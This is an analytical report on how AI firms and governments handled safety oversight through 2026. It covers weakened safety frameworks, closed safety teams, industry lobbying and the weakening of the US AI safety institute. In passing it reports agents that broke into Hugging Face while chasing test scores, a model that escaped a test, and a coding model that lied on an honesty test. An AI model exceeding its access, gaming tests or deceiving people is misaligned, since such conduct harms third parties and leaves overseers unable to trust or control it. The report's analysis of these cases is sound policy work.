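- Minutes of the meeting that approved the delay would show what alternatives leaders discussed, and whether they mentioned the incidents, competitors or the flotation.
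- Computing logs from November to January would show what Anthropic did with the capacity it had set aside for pretraining.

The logs could also show whether staff kept to the 14-day wait. An embedded evaluator with the access Amodei promised in September could check all of these records without publishing them.

### OpenAI's proposals for common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested that developers agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wanted to define the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

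Text comes to a model in small pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens in a test the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said newer models had fallen below 0.8. Lower numbers mean better predictions. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to more than 45% for the newer models. Pachocki associates the lower scores with big advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. New abilities might also appear between 0.68 and 0.70, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), though he doesn't know which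 ones.

Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. OpenAI measured it on its own internal code, and scores based on different data or different ways of dividing text are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed most of the progress made in between. Pachocki recognised some of these problems and proposed using perplexity alongside other measures.

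Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first one, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI's leaders relied on agreement between developers rather than on the law, as Amodei had wanted.

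OpenAI's proposals are a weaker counterexample than Anthropic's delay. Altman and Brockman cited their September pause, which followed an incident, as a reason for shared standards. They may also have expected new laws, since the Democrats had just won control of Congress. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reported that this could renew efforts to regulate AI. The one immediate change was that OpenAI began publishing its perplexity figures. These were useful to competitors, but publishing them gave nobody a new power to stop OpenAI's work.

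## What weakens safety functions between crises?

Safety oversight can also weaken without a crisis. Between October 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened parts of their safety frameworks, and OpenAI closed at least two teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI. The firms often loosened a rule, or interpreted it leniently, just as it was about to become burdensome to follow. They may have wanted to avoid the burden, but people also tend to discover that a rule doesn't work when they first try to apply it.

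### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It decided to track only abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and judged that persuasion did not qualify. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information.

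According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those investigations start after a model is in use, but under the original framework a high persuasion rating could have stopped its release. Fortune (2025) described the change as turning mandatory testing into a voluntary consideration.

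The revision also added the clause about careless rivals. OpenAI reasoned that a dangerous release by another firm would raise the risk to everyone, so its own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI promised to stay stricter than the rival, but this still ties its minimum standard to the least careful firm at the frontier. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

Another reason OpenAI gave for the revision was that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed a change that the company hadn't listed. OpenAI now promised to test versions of a model given extra training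 for dangerous tasks only if it planned to release the model's weights.

Parts of the new text were stricter. OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own category and began requiring a separate report on whether safeguards worked.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In a 2023 passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The company made several smaller changes before it gave up that pledge.

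In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model to need its ASL-3 safeguards, the company decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, rather than theft by a few employees.

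Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, made a much larger change that February.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations |
| A rival is less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, and would then press for regulation | Anthropic has no general duty to delay |
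| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic requires it at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| Reporting | Anthropic reports on capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic also reports on overall risk every three to six months |

The two remaining duties to delay concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. One applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies if every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has strong safeguards. So neither duty applies if even one close competitor lacks strong safeguards.

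The earlier policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if others did not match it, but now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

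Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching, leaving only a higher one. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, the company wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Under the old rule, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Shortly before the change, however, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which the old rule did not yet require.

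### Whether the old rules could have worked

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was not currently possible. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

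Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives the most detailed defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he was mainly correcting design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next major thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect was similar.

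He doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. A company that paused on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to understate its models' capabilities. Karnofsky, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Even so, a policy is badly designed if it penalizes a company for reporting honest results from tests it runs itself.

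Critics mostly object to how Anthropic presented the old policy. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it was better to abandon the commitments openly than to break them silently later, but says people had relied on them. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with dropping it, but still wanted Anthropic held accountable for the broken promise. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

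Both sides can be right, since a company can win undeserved trust with an impractical promise. Karnofsky's argument is strong against the particular thresholds and security standards in the old policy, but weaker as a reason for making so few firm commitments in the new one. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on rivals or on an uncertain test result.

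The new reports on overall risk give outsiders information they lacked before. METR later used them to compare Anthropic's public and private claims about the speed of its research. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside experts who have a say over its board, the power to request external reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic thus tightened one part of the policy within about two months of loosening another, again with no known crisis.

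thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a partial test. It shows that dropping the pledge did not stop the company from slowing down. But its leaders chose the delay and its length, and the old policy was meant to require a pause even when they would rather continue.

### The index of July 2026

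The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in areas including safety frameworks, testing, governance and openness, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
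|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four did worse and only Meta did better. No company scored above D+ for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the companies did not answer its survey, which may have lowered their marks for openness. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes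 that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+, especially since reviewers could choose how much weight to give each indicator. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. But the reviewers' comments sometimes went further than the texts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does leave room to proceed when industry-wide risk is high, though both its board and the trust must approve if its case for proceeding rests largely on how little its own models add to that risk.

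### Teams that closed

After dissolving its Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI closed two smaller groups. Both closures were presented as ordinary reorganisations.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams. Brundage later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

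A month before Brundage left, OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team to explain and promote the company's mission to employees and the public. It disbanded the team in February 2026. The leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", and the other six or seven members moved to different teams.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither accused their employer of a specific breach of its safety framework, so their departures are better evidence of discontent than of weakened safety rules.

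The July 2026 change affected more senior people. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote on 11 July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. OpenAI announced ten days later that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the reorganisation was not a response to that crisis. The dispute over whether OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team dates from the same month. There is no detailed public account of where the safety staff went.

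An executive who runs both research and safety could help safety staff by involving them while researchers are still planning a training run. But that executive must also weigh any delay against the progress of their own research. If the safety staff disagree with the decision, they have no separate executive to take their case to the chief executive. NASA had a similar problem when its safety staff depended on the programmes they were meant to check.

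Safety staff can continue their work after moving to other teams, and some may have more influence when they work closely with the people who build models. However, their work becomes harder to see. A team has a leader who can complain about its budget, as Leike did, but nobody outside the company would notice if ten reassigned researchers gradually spent less time on safety.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

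A firm can also weaken a rule by interpreting it loosely. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists requirements that include safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from autonomously causing severe harm, and might include close monitoring or strong evidence that the model follows instructions.

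Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, reports that OpenAI began its safety report by saying it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, the company acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also carry out a long series of actions without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Adler and thezvi concluded that the wording was clear.

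The framework's text mostly supports the critics. The column that lists the required safeguards contains no condition about working independently. The next column gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it describes the danger of a model that combines hacking skill with independence. But if independence is a condition, OpenAI can avoid the safeguard for as long as it lacks a good test for it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promised to assume the worst plausible result when it suspects a model of hiding its abilities, and it could have done the same here.

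No independent body could settle the question before the model's release. California's SB 53 allows fines for firms that break their own frameworks, but Gallagher points out that the maximum is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was valued at $730 billion.

The disputed safeguard concerned the kind of danger that appeared five months later, when a model that OpenAI was not monitoring broke out of a test. Nobody has shown that a stricter reading in February would have prevented the breakout, but it would have made OpenAI examine the problem sooner.

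Gallagher describes similar behaviour at other firms. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had done additional tests, but it did not publish them at the time.

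### Why the rules weaken

In the study of drug companies, attention to safety faded as time passed after an error. The AI firms' rule changes don't fit that pattern well, because their models were becoming more dangerous and the firms said so. Anthropic removed its entry-level researcher threshold when it could barely rule out that its models had crossed it. Confidence after a quiet period may have made safety staff easier to reassign, but there is little direct evidence that it caused the rule changes.

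Staff turnover explains the closure of safety teams better than it explains the revision of safety policies. When Brundage left, AGI Readiness lost the person best placed to defend it. But Anthropic's pledge to pause did not disappear through newcomers forgetting its purpose, since Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined the company.

Release deadlines probably mattered more. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before a release that depended on it, and OpenAI and xAI found exceptions for models they were releasing at the time. The timing is some evidence of deadline pressure, but it would be much the same if staff had not examined the rules closely until they had to use them.

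The firms themselves emphasise competition. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for enormous training runs will not tolerate rules that reduce their returns. Gallagher treats Anthropic's rewrite as support for that prediction. Yet Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore weakened the policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

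Some rules were also poor guesses about a technology that nobody understood well. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin, based on a sixfold increase in computing power, between a model's current abilities and the next threshold. The company later admitted that its methods could not measure such a margin with confidence, so keeping the requirement would not have made anyone safer.

A correction of this kind should keep the original aim and offer another way to achieve it. Anthropic's change to the safety margin roughly did this, because the company still had to estimate how further improvements would affect a model's abilities. Its change to the pause pledge did not, because Anthropic can tell the public in its new reports that a model is too dangerous without having to stop.

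## Who resists stronger oversight of AI firms, and how?

President Donald Trump, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and a few wealthy investors led the resistance to stronger oversight of AI firms in 2026. But Anthropic's chief executive asked for binding rules, and more than 1,100 employees of AI firms asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. The opponents of oversight barely changed their arguments after the summer's break-ins, but they became more cautious after an election went against them.

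### What the opponents say

Trump resists stronger oversight of AI firms mainly because of competition with China. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* reports that he expects the race to have a winner and a loser, with probably no second place. He also thinks the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, and that AI firms should mostly regulate themselves.

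Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, wants the United States to develop AI quickly whatever China does. In a CBS News interview covered by Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, he said the country should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". He calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. He thinks a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, without new laws or an industry-wide slowdown.

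Huang also doubts that the danger is real. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after advising labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible because Huang accepts that a lab may stop itself but rejects a general slowdown. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* notes that Nvidia profits directly from the growth of AI infrastructure.

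Zuckerberg says AI labs can regulate themselves under pressure from the market and the courts. He wrote on 15 September that people won't use agents that disobey them and that firms are liable if their systems cause harm. His main example is that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety without asking rivals to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also supports independent evaluators.

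This argument works best for harm to customers. Agents trying to score higher on a test attacked Hugging Face, which could happen without dissatisfying any customer. Liability could protect such victims only if they find out who harmed them, and no firm can pay for a disaster that costs more than the firm is worth.

Trade groups emphasise the cost of regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

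Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, complains that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a real defect, but it concerns consumer services and has little bearing on whether a frontier developer should report incidents.

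### Control over appointments and votes

A chief executive who controls a company's shareholder votes can ignore its board. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls xAI. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case at Nvidia in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him by 23 November after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

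The scandal concerned espionage and chip exports rather than AI safety. The directors also had another reason to reverse themselves, because Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned. Still, a board will find it harder to discipline an executive whom the president wants to keep.

### Dependence on the firms for growth and defence

AI firms have structural power because governments want the investment and technology they provide. Trump made the firms' argument on 29 September, when he suggested that data centres would "be forced to go overseas or other locations" if local opposition continued.

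Chip exports show how useful this position can be. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. These approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition with China leaves no room for safety rules. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة التكنولوجيا بعد الانتخابات... نهاية «شهر العسل» أم إعادة تفاوض على النفوذ؟* reports that the administration defends the deal by saying it excludes Nvidia's two newest generations of chips so that American firms stay ahead.

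Dependence protects a single firm much less than it protects the industry. After Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon used its buying power against those limits and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were then said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the military's pressure.

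### Campaign money

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The network supports a single federal framework for AI instead of state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), Meta launched a separate super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

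Supporters of regulation also get money from the industry. Their main network is Public First. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by the network's Public First Action.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. An advertisement claimed that his approach would "crush innovation" and "fail to keep people safe", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The network spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June.

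His defeat is weaker evidence of the network's power than it appears, because Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The threat to lawmakers may matter more than the result. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, argues that the network wanted to intimidate them into staying quiet about AI safety.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals, though other outlets' figures differ:

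| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, and it lost most of the riskier races it entered. Both networks spent far less than Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election.

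### The campaign against state AI laws

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters want companies to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Critics fear that Congress will remove the states' rules and put little in their place.

The campaign against state AI laws has mostly failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

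Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more moderate attempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft in June, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The act would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

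On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports a bipartisan recommendation from the country's governors that Washington handle national and international risks and the states keep their authority over how people use AI.

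### Weaker measures in place of stronger ones

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled against it, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

This resembles the policy substitution in police reform, but the lawsuits may not be the main cause. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and the state had already postponed it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's limited access for embedded assessors and the voluntary White House accord are taking the place of stronger measures.

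### The people who ask for limits

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI firms published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

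The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count made soon after publication, which used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce:

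| Firm | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign the letter, though senior researchers were more likely to. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Few people from xAI appear to have signed, although Musk later supported Amodei's call to pace development.

The signers also disagreed about what should follow. One OpenAI researcher wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". thezvi replied that vaguer wording allowed more people to sign. That is probably true, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of support for any particular rule.

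The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws want to go further than those laws. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Which positions cost a firm something

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while asking for new rules. Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* (2026) notes that he did not name Anthropic, which had asked for permission to work with rivals to slow some development. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could keep today's leading companies ahead.

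One way to test it is to ask who would bear the cost of each position.

| Position | Cost to the firm | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses some military uses | The Pentagon labels it a risk | They can take the work |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | They can catch up |
| Meta delays Muse | Several months | They can release first |
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the July letter | Very little for now | Very little for now |
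| Amodei proposes a compulsory wait before using new models for research | Slower research | Slower research |
| Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation | Very little | Some lose a cheap way to catch up |
| Nvidia opposes a slowdown | None, since it sells the chips | Other chip makers benefit too |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a crackdown on distillation while denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The crackdown would protect Anthropic's lead, whether or not it improved security.

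Anthropic's other positions are hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit that explanation well either, because it would spare small competitors by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a position that hurts a company in some ways can still benefit it in others, such as by giving it a reputation that attracts safety-minded staff and customers. Whether a position hurts the company that holds it also doesn't show who is right about the risks, since Huang's view doesn't hurt Nvidia and could still be correct.

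### What changed after the break-ins and the election

The July break-in changed Altman's public position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading supporter of faster AI who called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

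But the industry was already divided, as its rival campaign networks show, and the break-ins did not win over the main opponents of stronger oversight. In late September, Huang challenged Amodei at the White House over his warnings about AI (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). Zuckerberg defended self-regulation six weeks after Meta disclosed that its model had hacked a company.

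Some opponents changed tactics. Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million in September. By late October, only 5% of the two big networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept that attributes the retreat to public hostility towards data centres and AI. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports Leading the Future's own explanation, that money works better in primaries. The group plans to spend again in 2028.

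Before the congressional elections on 3 November, Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Five days after the Republicans lost Congress, he softened his language, telling *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States far behind China. This fits the pattern in Buenos Aires, where the governor reformed the police only after his party lost an election, although Trump has so far said only that he might accept limits.

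Voters' anger may also lead to rules that have little to do with the safety of frontier models. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The Associated Press found that about three-quarters opposed a data centre in their community, but only about a quarter considered the issue decisive. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader, plans to prioritise protecting people from higher energy costs, while Trahan wants independent tests of advanced models.

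Data centres have also divided the Republicans. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* reports that Senator Josh Hawley now supports a national moratorium on building them. Firms can respond to that pressure by paying for schools or electricity, as the executives at the White House lunch had agreed to do, without giving anyone more power over how they train their models.

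## Do governments strengthen AI oversight only after crises?

Governments wrote their first binding rules for advanced AI before any AI disaster, and some later weakened or postponed those rules, also without a crisis. The break-ins of summer 2026 led to many official announcements, but by the end of November no US federal agency had gained a new power over frontier developers as a result.

### What governments built before any disaster

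The EU was already working on its AI Act before the alarm over AI in 2023, but that alarm changed the law's content. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The proposal mainly covered risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models, including safety tests and incident reports for the most capable ones. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and these duties began to apply in August 2025.

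In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Within days, Britain and the United States announced public AI safety institutes. The institutes could test models and advise developers, but they could not demand access to a model or stop its release. The American institute's early work included guidelines on how developers can prevent misuse of their models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

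Reporting duties also came early. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count four jurisdictions that had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. These rules differ widely in purpose. China's, for example, requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

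### How the American institute weakened

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and so ended developers' duty to report training runs. That June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a pivot away from "safety", and reports that the institute's consortium of about 280 outside organisations later dropped the word from its name too.

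Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so a new name alone is weak evidence of how strong a government's oversight is. Funding is better evidence, and the American institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The institute's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Bennet (2026) reported the resignation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

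The institute does not seem to have grown stronger after the crisis, as it should have if crises reliably strengthened overseers. In August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. In November the institute still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent agency was filling in.

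CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* covers an October report that the administration planned to transfer three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the institute's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding.

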